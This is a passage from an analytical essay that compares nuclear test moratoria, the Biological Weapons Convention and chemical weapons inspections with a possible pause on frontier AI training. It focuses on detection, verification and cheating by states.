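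All of these models treat better information about a rival as helpful on the whole, apart from its price and the hesitation it can cause in *Racing to Ruin*. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that while states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, they may well compete harder when they discover they are close. Gan's model avoids this problem because it assumes both sides know the gap from the start. In practice inspectors would reveal it, and the countries that need the most monitoring in Gan's model are those with the smallest gap.

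## Nuclear test moratoria: promises to stop while others stop

Since 1958, governments have made promises about nuclear testing much like Anthropic's about AI. On four occasions, at least one nuclear power stopped some or all of its tests without a treaty, and said or implied that it would hold off only while others did. Unlike Gan's model, which uses invented payoffs, these cases show what governments did with real rivals and imperfect instruments for detecting tests.

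| Period | Who stopped | Stated or implied condition | Who tested anyway | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | The other side doesn't test | France | The Soviet Union resumed |
| 1963, atmosphere only | United States | Others don't test in the atmosphere | France and China, in later years | A treaty within two months |
| 1985–87 | Soviet Union | The United States joins | United States and others | The Soviet Union resumed |
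| Since 1990–92 | Soviet Union (then Russia), United States, later the other major powers | Varies | India, Pakistan, North Korea | A treaty that never took effect; strain since 2025 |

### Three powers stop, 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The suspension would begin on October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Ogle, who ran weapons tests for the Los Alamos laboratory before and after these years, records in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for talks but not the moratorium.

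Both sides hurried to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union continued until November 3, which freed Eisenhower from his pledge under its own terms. On November 7, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared the United States relieved of any obligation but said it would keep the suspension "for the time being" and hoped the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union did, and the moratorium lasted 34 months. It would have lasted about a week if Eisenhower had ended the suspension as soon as the Soviet Union broke his condition.

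The two governments' promises then diverged. In August 1959 the Soviet government said that it would not resume testing "if the Western Powers do not resume tests", in the text carried by the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. That December, Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself free to test from January 1960, and he promised only to announce any resumption first.

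France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the United States and Britain of dragging out the talks so that their ally could finish, and warned that more French tests might compel his country to resume. The 1959 pledge didn't settle whether French tests counted, because France was plainly a Western power but could hardly "resume" tests it had never suspended. This ambiguity about who was covered gave Moscow an excuse to resume testing when it wanted one.

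By the summer of 1961 each superpower would have preferred that the other resume nuclear testing first. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) judged that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume early, which would have freed them to test and left Washington with the blame. When the United States didn't, they had to decide whether to go first. In Washington the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been pressing President Kennedy to test since February, and a Gallup poll in July found the public in favor by more than two to one. On August 30 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later.

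### How ready each side was

The Soviet Union had long been preparing to resume testing. According to *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005), it used the moratorium to build an extensive area on those Arctic islands for explosions of around 100 megatons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The CIA thought that contingency work at the test sites had gone on for many months before Moscow decided to resume, probably in late July. The pace of the tests also suggests long preparation. Ogle's book counts 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, which is too many devices to design and build in a few weeks.

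The decision to resume testing seems to have come late, though somewhat earlier than the CIA thought. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), Khrushchev summoned his weapons scientists on July 10 and told them that tests would start that fall. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that the tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to others. The largest bomb of the series, which was also the largest ever exploded, was detonated about four months after it was approved, in a casing left over from a project abandoned in the 1950s. Its official Russian yield is 50 megatons, while other sources give figures as high as 63. The idea for a 100-megaton design apparently dates from 1960 at the earliest, so whoever started work on the Arctic test area may have had smaller bombs in mind.

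None of this proves that Moscow meant to cheat from the start. A cautious government keeps its test site ready when its rival's promise can lapse, and the Pentagon had similar plans. Defense Secretary McElroy told the president, in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, that he had ordered preparations in 1959 for a limited test series from February 1960 and a larger one overseas by the middle of that year. But most of the American preparation was not kept up. The task force that had run the Pacific tests dissolved, and the sites there deteriorated. Notes in a nuclear archive kept by the human rights group ICAAD show no budget for test readiness in Nevada between June 1960 and early 1961.

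The United States still fired an underground shot on September 15, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but largely for show. The general in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than what they learned from the explosion. Underground sites were available mostly because other programs had paid for tunnels. The United States didn't begin testing in the atmosphere, where the Soviet Union was making its gains, until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption. The series, held in the Pacific, totaled about 40 megatons, according to Wellerstein. Khalturin and colleagues put the total for Soviet atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya alone at about 219 megatons in 1961 and 1962.

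In Gan's terms, the finding was immediate but the restart was slow. The colleagues who finished Ogle's book after his death concluded that a country can respond quickly only if it keeps its experts and equipment busy with closely related work during a pause. Congress and the Joint Chiefs agreed. In 1963 they made readiness to resume atmospheric tests a condition of supporting a treaty, and the Air Force kept special aircraft and crews for the purpose. By 1975 the Air Force had withdrawn its support and President Ford had struck the word "promptly" from the commitment. Keeping the threat to restart credible is expensive, and it gets harder to fund the longer a pause holds.

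Yet the breakout did little to change the nuclear balance. The United States had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union both before and after the series. The editors of Ogle's book, and Robert Thorn of Los Alamos, whom they quote, saw a different problem with the pause. The laboratories had certified some weapons during it without testing them, and later tests showed that some didn't work properly. Thorn told Congress this in 1985 while arguing against a test ban, and his laboratory depended on testing, but he described specific failures on his own side. Pausing can therefore harm parties that keep their pledges too.

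### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear test in the open air is hard to miss because it releases radioactive debris and makes a pressure wave that instruments can detect across continents. A message in the ICAAD archive shows that three acoustic stations had detected the first of the resumed Soviet tests by early afternoon Washington time on September 1, 1961, although seismic and electromagnetic instruments had detected nothing. Confirming that the explosion was nuclear would take until at least September 4.

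A ban on underground tests was hard to verify because explosions could be mistaken for earthquakes. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be policed. They designed a network of about 170 control posts on land, plus ships, which they thought would detect one-kiloton explosions in the atmosphere and identify about 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, pushes in some directions and pulls in others. If the first movement at enough stations is a push, an explosion is the likelier cause, but weak signals disappear into the Earth's background shaking. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land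 to look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles around each one.

This was a large advance on what existed. American instruments at the time could almost always detect a 10-kiloton underground explosion but, according to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, could not identify it as nuclear.

New tests soon showed that the Geneva experts' estimates were too optimistic. The experts had extrapolated them from a single underground test of 1.7 kilotons, which the United States had fired in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958, in the rush before the moratorium, it fired several more, and the seismic waves were weaker than expected. One adviser called the new data "considerably more reliable" than the old in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The data raised the smallest yield that the network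 could distinguish from an earthquake to around 20 kilotons. Soviet negotiators, who had signed an agreed report, suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out of it.

Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling, makes the test even harder to detect. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* traces the idea to *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a March 1959 report by four physicists at RAND, a research institute close to the US Air Force. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock only flexes and springs back, so the wave is far weaker. The theory predicted that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of roughly 300. In 1966 the United States tested this by setting off a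 380-ton nuclear explosion in a cavity left by an earlier one in a Mississippi salt dome, and the signal shrank by a factor of about 70. At that rate, five kilotons would look like 70 tons. But a country hiding a five-kiloton test would have to dig a cavity some 85 meters across, hundreds of meters down, and dispose of the salt without anybody noticing.

The U.S. government responded by funding Project Vela, which began in 1959 and 1960 and covered research on underground explosions (Vela Uniform), ground instruments to detect tests in space (Vela Sierra) and satellites for the same purpose (Vela Hotel). The project turned seismology from a small academic field into a well-funded one and equipped more than a hundred standard seismic stations around the world.

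Vela's work on verifying a test ban also overlapped with preparations for breaking one. American scientists wanted to set off hidden explosions to learn what they looked like. Ogle's book lists Vela among the labels under which the United States built eight or ten sites in Nevada that could take a full-scale nuclear test. In 1961 Washington offered to let Soviet inspectors look at the devices it would use for the research. Without such an offer, the other side could not tell a verification experiment from a weapons test.

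Nobody could prove that underground tests weren't happening during the moratorium. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, said publicly that the Soviet Union had been secretly testing all along. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said there was no convincing evidence of this. In 1961 the Soviet foreign minister asked Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, whether he thought the Russians were testing. Rusk replied that it was difficult to know and that a negative is always hard to prove. The suspicion alone weakened American support for the moratorium.

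### Kennedy's pledge and the 1963 treaty

The Geneva talks got stuck on how many times a year inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In April 1961 the United States and Britain proposed a ban exempting underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75, then thought to mean about 20 kilotons, with a three-year voluntary moratorium on those smaller tests. They wanted up to 20 inspections a year in each country. In May they lowered this to a minimum of 12, with one visit for every five eligible tremors beyond that minimum. The Soviet Union would accept at most three, a number it openly called political, and wanted a veto over the organization that would carry out the inspections. Khrushchev regarded inspection as spying. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections and the Soviets still offered two or three.

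On June 10, 1963, Kennedy set that quarrel aside and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as others did not: "We will not be the first to resume." According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told an American envoy that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July and initialed a treaty on July 25. The pledge was easy to make because both countries had finished long atmospheric series at the end of 1962 and had plenty of data to analyze. It was also easy to check because each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from its own territory.

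The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provides for no inspections, and it allows underground tests as long as their radioactive debris stays inside the testing country. The negotiators banned almost exactly those tests that could be reliably detected from a distance. The first two Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions, were launched a week after the treaty took effect.

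The treaty ended most fallout and probably ended the race to bigger bombs. In March 1963, after two years of calling the giant Soviet bomb pointless, the Pentagon formally asked for the highest yield that a B-52 could carry, but the ban made such weapons very hard to develop. The treaty did much less to slow testing overall. It moved tests underground, where monitors could detect the least. Khalturin and colleagues count 496 Soviet underground tests, nearly all of them after the treaty, including one of about 4.2 megatons in 1973.

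A pause with a published start date gives everybody a reason to hurry beforehand. The superpowers signed a second treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976, and the largest Soviet tests peaked shortly before that date. There was a similar rush in 1958, and again in 1995 and 1996, when France and China ran final series before signing a full ban.

### Moscow stops alone, 1985 to 1987

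In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, through the end of 1986. The Reagan administration refused to join because it wanted tests to develop new weapons and check old ones. It also still distrusted Moscow for breaking out of an earlier moratorium in 1961. The foreword to Ogle's book, dated September 1985, says his history shows the Soviets "capable of secret preparations for elaborate tests". The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

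This episode did more to improve detection than to restrain testing. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. That July, American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan within about 200 kilometers of the main Soviet test site, closer than any official American inspector had ever come. Data from the stations showed that the ground there was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, which made small explosions easier to detect. The presence of the stations also made it harder for American officials to argue that the Soviet Union would never admit foreign monitors.

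Governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. American officials had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, partly because their formula for converting seismic magnitudes into yields was based on Nevada's rock. Kazakhstan's rock carries seismic waves better, so the same explosion registers a higher magnitude there. To settle the dispute, each country let the other measure one of its explosions, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September, both between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Americans used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield, which the experimenters could compare with distant seismic readings. Two years later both countries ratified the 1974 treaty with new inspection rules.

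### The moratoria since 1990

The last Soviet test took place on October 24, 1990. Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, recounts that Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium in 1991 and the United States followed in 1992. Russia and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty has never entered into force, because it needs ratification by all 44 states that had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Legally, the major powers' restraint still rests on little more than matching national promises.

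The treaty's monitoring network works anyway. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, most of them already operating, to detect waves in the ground, oceans and air, as well as radioactive particles and gases. Its designers aimed to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere on Earth, and in most places it can detect smaller ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in its record, though the record would not show a failure that nobody knows about.

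North Korea's six nuclear tests have been the best trial of the network, which detected all of them. The first, in 2006, was below one kiloton, and more than 20 seismic stations recorded it even though the network was only partly built. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the explosion, the kind of evidence that distinguishes a nuclear blast from a chemical one. The largest test, in 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, and most estimates of its yield range from 100 to 250 kilotons. Reliable detection didn't discourage North Korea, because it wanted the world to know about its tests.

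The arguments that began in 2025 concern very small explosions. On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and soon afterward he said that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary said the plan involved only tests without a nuclear chain reaction. Days later, President Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations.

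In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, and using decoupling to hide it. China denied it. The organization that runs the network reported that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart that day. Both were far weaker than a 500-ton explosion would produce, which is roughly the smallest test the network can reliably detect, and the organization could not determine their cause.

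This is the problem Rusk faced, though the detection threshold is now perhaps 40 times lower. Better instruments have narrowed the range of yields at which a state could test undetected, but a ban on tests of any yield will always leave such a range. An accusation of testing in that range can weaken a moratorium whether or not it is true, as the false-alarm calculation in the last section suggests.

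### Whether detection or political will came first

The 1963 treaty supports the case that detection matters, because governments banned the tests they could monitor from a distance and left out those they could not. Richards and Zavales argue in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the main technical issues in monitoring a complete ban were all apparent by then, but negotiators finished such a ban only after three more decades of seismology. The 1958 data and the decoupling theory gave opponents of a ban their best arguments, and Kennedy told Khrushchev that the Senate would never accept a treaty with a Soviet veto over inspections. Joint measurements in 1988 were soon followed by the ratification of a treaty that had already waited 14 years. Without trusted instruments, a leader who wants restraint may not be able to win support for it at home.

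The dates, however, suggest that political will mattered more than the means of verification. The 1958 moratorium began with no inspection system in place. On September 3, 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Kennedy and the British prime minister offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that would rely on existing means of detection. Khrushchev accepted roughly those terms in 1963. The instruments hadn't changed much in those 22 months, but the leaders had been through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis and had completed their test series. In 1986 Moscow let American scientists set up monitoring equipment next to its test site, and Washington kept testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still isn't in force, although its monitoring network, the best ever built, has existed for two decades.

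On balance, the record suggests that political will determined when governments stopped testing, and their ability to detect tests determined how much they were prepared to put in a treaty. It gives little support to the view that better monitoring will by itself bring about a pause. Detection deters a government only if it fears the response, and the 1961 case is the hardest to reconcile with that view. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly that year because its leaders thought the tests were worth the international outcry.

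### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear test releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second, and some of that energy crosses borders as waves and gas whatever the tester does. A test ban can therefore rely mostly on national technical means (a state's own remote sensors) and on a network of stations outside the suspect country. A training run takes weeks or months and sends out nothing comparable. It draws a great deal of electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data center running finished models for customers. Baker is fairly hopeful about verifying limits on AI, but doesn't propose an equivalent to remote detection. He looks to mechanisms on the chips and inspectors who check them, which brings back the question of access that held up the test ban for decades.

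The length of a training run helps monitors in one respect, because they might catch it halfway through and stop it, whereas they learn of a nuclear test only when it is over. A training run is probably more like the months of quiet Soviet preparation before September 1961, which American officials either missed or did little about. Most of what matters in AI happens during that quiet stage, and it doesn't end with an explosion from which everyone could learn that the pause is over.

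A nuclear test moratorium and a pause on AI training also stop different things. During the test moratoria, the nuclear powers kept their bombs, built more of them and went on designing new ones. Eisenhower promised in 1959 that weapons research would continue. Testing mainly showed whether a design worked. Training produces the AI model itself, so halting it would set a developer back much more than halting tests set back a nuclear power, and a secret training run could benefit a cheating developer much more than 45 explosions benefited Khrushchev.

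The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and Baker still thinks AI should follow that precedent. He would build an incomplete system early, with legal powers that governments could extend quickly if they later wanted stronger verification. The test bans also expanded in stages, covering atmospheric tests in 1963, large underground tests in 1976 and all tests in 1996, though the 1996 treaty has not entered into force. But this took 33 years, and for most of that time countries continued the permitted kind of testing without slowing down.

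## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is probably the closest precedent for a pause that its members take on trust. It banned all germ weapons, although an inspector could then hardly tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. The same governments had limited the 1963 test ban to roughly what their instruments could detect. The Soviet Union, which helped write the convention, violated it on an enormous scale from the day it took effect.

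### How a total ban came to have no inspectors

President Nixon gave up the United States' large germ weapons program on November 25, 1969. He renounced every method of biological warfare, confined American research to defensive work such as immunization, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks. He did not make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. The Vietnam War had stirred up public criticism of the program, according to the National Security Archive. Diplomats were also pressing for a decision. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarizes a letter in which the American representative at the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled.

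Under the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the United States would keep chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon gave up biological weapons because officials believed they had little use for a country that already had nuclear ones, and that it would be unwise to show poorer countries a cheap substitute. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had given his former colleague Henry Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and added little to the American arsenal. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, drift with the wind, and can infect the side that releases them. However, American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could cover very large areas.

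Britain's 1969 draft of a separate ban on biological weapons would have had the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union first resisted separating biological from chemical weapons, then offered its own text in 1971 without the provision for investigations, and the United States accepted this. Few officials thought a ban on weapons they didn't want was worth a fight over inspection, which the Soviet Union had refused for years in the test ban talks.

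The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members may never develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, and they had nine months to destroy what they held. Lawyers call this rule a general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by a reporting service that follows the Convention's meetings, explains that it bans everything relevant unless the holder has a permitted purpose and an amount that matches it. The rule therefore covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, but inspectors can't observe a purpose the way they can count warheads. Inspectors can measure the size of an AI training run, but a limit based on size goes out of date.

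A member that suspects a breach has two options, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article V obliges members to consult each other about problems. Under Article VI, a member can ask the Security Council to investigate, and all members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The complaint must include evidence, which a country without inspectors usually lacks, and any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one of itself. The Trench (2018), a research blog on chemical and biological disarmament, calls Article V vague and says members have never elaborated on how Article VI should work.

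No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. When the UN Security Council voted on whether to investigate, two members were in favor, three were against and ten abstained.

### Biopreparat

In 1973 and 1974, after signing the Convention and before it took effect, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise that made medicines and vaccines. Some of its institutes did make them, but its main purpose was to bring modern molecular biology into a weapons program that the army had run since the 1920s. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its height and the whole program about 60,000, at dozens of sites. Other historians' totals differ somewhat but are similar in scale. Alibek had run a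 plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that was built to make 300 tons of anthrax in ten months if war came.

By then an accident had nearly exposed the program. On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and at least 66 people died over the following weeks. Alibek, who wasn't there, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

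Reports reached the West within months. In March 1980, while the Convention's members were meeting in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that people had caught anthrax from infected meat. This was reasonable, since anthrax is common in livestock and earlier outbreaks had occurred in the region. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, with medical details, and Meselson, who had arranged their visit, found it plausible.

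American officials weakened their case with another accusation. In 1981 they said that the Soviet Union was supplying toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia, where refugees described a sticky "yellow rain". Meselson and others examined samples and found that they were largely pollen, dropped by swarms of bees. Within two years, the American government had made one accusation that was true and another that was very likely false, and Meselson had doubted both. Without access, outsiders had no good way to tell which was true.

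### Reconstructing the outbreak from the dead

The proof came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993 that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers worked from gravestones, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a list of the dead that officials had used to compensate families. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue from 42 autopsies. The damage was concentrated in the chest lymph nodes, which meant the victims had inhaled the spores.

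The team then mapped each patient's daytime location, at home or at work, in the days before the outbreak. Most fell in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in several villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Contaminated meat would have caused cases around the shops and kitchens that handled it, which don't lie in a straight line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line on April 2, and on few other days around then. Some of the patients were reservists who had been near the compound only because a course there began on April 2.

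Meselson and colleagues published the result in *Science* in November 1994. They calculated that the laboratory could have released less than a gram of spores.

### What defectors and visitors added

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a program that was far larger than Western intelligence had thought and was working on antibiotic-resistant plague. The British and American governments raised the matter with Gorbachev privately because they needed his cooperation on many other issues and a public complaint would have ended in a Soviet veto.

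In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They knew from Pasechnik what to look for, and they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols. Their hosts said it was all for vaccines and defense and refused to open some areas. At one institute a researcher let slip that the staff worked with smallpox, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only at a laboratory in Moscow. The visitors left sure that they had seen a weapons program, but they had no evidence that would have convinced a doubter.

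Soviet experts visited American sites that December. Alibek was among them, and he wrote that he had always believed the United States was cheating too. He found disused buildings and changed his mind. He emigrated the next year and told the Americans how the whole Soviet program was organized.

In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered the program closed. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. These took place at civilian sites but never at the Russian army's biological laboratories, and they petered out in the mid-1990s. Russia has not fully accounted for the Soviet program, according to the reference article *Biological Weapons Convention*. Since 2021 the US State Department has said it thinks Russia still has an offensive program.

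The program stayed unproven for many years. Pasechnik talked 14 years and 7 months after the Convention took effect in March 1975, and Yeltsin admitted to the program after about 17 years. The scientific proof about Sverdlovsk came 15 years and 7 months after the release. In Gan's model of an AI pause, monitors need to make 0.032 findings a month to deter a breakout when the response window is 12 months. One finding in the 175 months before Pasechnik talked is about 0.006 a month, less than a fifth of the required rate. At that pace, the chance of discovering a breakout within its first year is about 7 percent. One case is a poor basis for a rate, but it's hard to see how the real rate could have been near the required one, when tens of thousands of people worked in the program and nobody so senior had come forward in all that time.

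### Attempts to add inspectors

Members began serious work on verification once they knew about the Soviet program. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts called VEREX assessed 21 possible measures, from reading scientific journals and tracking exports to taking samples on site. They concluded that no single measure would show whether a country was complying, but that some would be useful in combination.

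Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The draft would have set up an organization whose inspectors regularly visited declared sites and could investigate suspicious ones. After six years, members still disagreed about export controls and how far the visits should go. The chair proposed a compromise in the spring of 2001, but that July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no changes would make it acceptable. He argued that the inspections would not catch or deter a determined cheat, that they could expose American defenses against germ weapons and drug companies' trade secrets, and that the protocol could undermine the export controls that kept equipment from suspect countries.

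The argument about catching cheats was strong, given what had happened in 1991. Biopreparat's institutes could have declared themselves as vaccine makers and shown inspectors around. Supporters replied that nobody was promising proof, and that having to file declarations and expect visitors would at least make cheating more expensive and riskier. They also pointed out that the inspections were weak partly because the Americans had insisted on limiting them.

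Two months later *The New York Times* revealed another reason for American discomfort. US agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax altered to defeat vaccines. In a project called Bacchus, the Pentagon had also built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial parts, for about $1.6 million, to see whether anybody would notice. The government said all of this was defensive, and it may well have been, but an inspector who found it in another country would probably have reported a violation.

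Work on verification then stalled for two decades. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, describes the Convention as essentially a gentleman's agreement and reports that a growing number of specialists think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can make both treatments and weapons. The International Science Council (2025) considers the traditional tools (lists of dangerous germs and visits to facilities) increasingly inadequate now that biologists have AI.

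President Trump unexpectedly reopened the question of verification in September 2025, telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin's spokesman called the idea brilliant. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the United States then submitted no working paper, and that Thomas DiNanno, the US official who soon afterward accused China of a hidden nuclear test, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. He listed uses for AI such as filling in reporting forms, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He didn't raise verification until his last paragraph, and he didn't connect it to AI.

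Other proposals are more specific but similar in ambition. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggests using AI to help with laboratory oversight, export controls and members' reports. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* looks at procurement networks and satellite images and calls for lasting human oversight. Software that finds patterns could plausibly produce more leads, but it would not get anyone into a Russian army laboratory to follow them up.

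A working group that members created in 2022 has been drafting recommendations. By February 2026 everyone accepted that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a further group to discuss compliance and verification. They disagreed about whether to mention legally binding measures and about the new group's scope, which the United States wanted to limit to the bans on having weapons and the duty to destroy them. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, including nearly all of the passage on what the verification talks might cover. But any member can block the report, and if it fails, the agreed parts lapse too. An Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference warned that the process could collapse.

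The last scheduled session opened on December 7, 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree and noted that the Convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Any agreement would be to hold more talks about verification, 52 years after the ban took effect.

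### Did the ban do any good?

Critics of unverified promises say that the Convention disarmed countries that complied while giving cover to those that cheated. The United States destroyed its biological weapons while the Soviet Union built the largest such program in history behind a civilian front. South Africa, another member, ran a smaller program in the 1980s. Critics less often mention that a country that kept its promise had no way to show it. Alibek, for example, believed that the Americans were cheating too.

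Nixon gave up biological weapons more than two years before the Convention opened for signature, so the United States would probably have had none in 1980 with or without it. This weakens the argument that the Convention disarmed the honest. It is also unclear what the Soviet Union gained by keeping its weapons. It spent a great deal, killed dozens of its own citizens, and never used the weapons or got anything for them in negotiations.

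Defenders say the ban set a norm that nearly every country has kept. CBW Events argues that germ weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared, and gives the Convention much of the credit. An inspected ban was not achievable in 1972, because Moscow would have refused it and inspectors had no quick way to identify a strain from trace samples. Without the treaty, the British and American governments would have had weaker grounds for confronting Gorbachev in 1990 about the Soviet germ weapons program.

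The two sides mostly agree about the facts but differ over why so many countries abstained. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) observes that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and may well infect the attacker. If this is why countries did without them, the Convention deserves less credit, because most of its members gave up something they barely wanted. The norm probably had some effect, especially on undecided countries. But the Soviet leadership, which valued the weapons, signed the ban and then expanded its program. A pause on frontier AI would require every party to give up something it values highly, so the Soviet case is a better guide to how a pause would go than the countries that complied.

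### What inspectors changed for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the verification system that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories to an organization in The Hague, whose inspectors check them. The organization has about 500 employees, while the Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of about four. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tons. Chemical weapons are easier to monitor because an army needs tons of nerve agent and the factories must buy particular ingredients in bulk, while someone growing bacteria can start from a vial.

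Small secret programs have still survived. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over chemical weapons, including the nerve agent used in 2018 against a former Russian spy in England, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none ever has. The inspectors have been very good at checking what governments declared but much less effective at finding undeclared programs.

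### Biology and AI compared

| Feature | Biological weapons | Frontier AI | Which is easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of facility | A few rooms can be enough | One or more very large data centers | AI |
| Civilian use of the same equipment | Vaccines, medicines, beer | Running AI models for customers, ordinary research | Neither |
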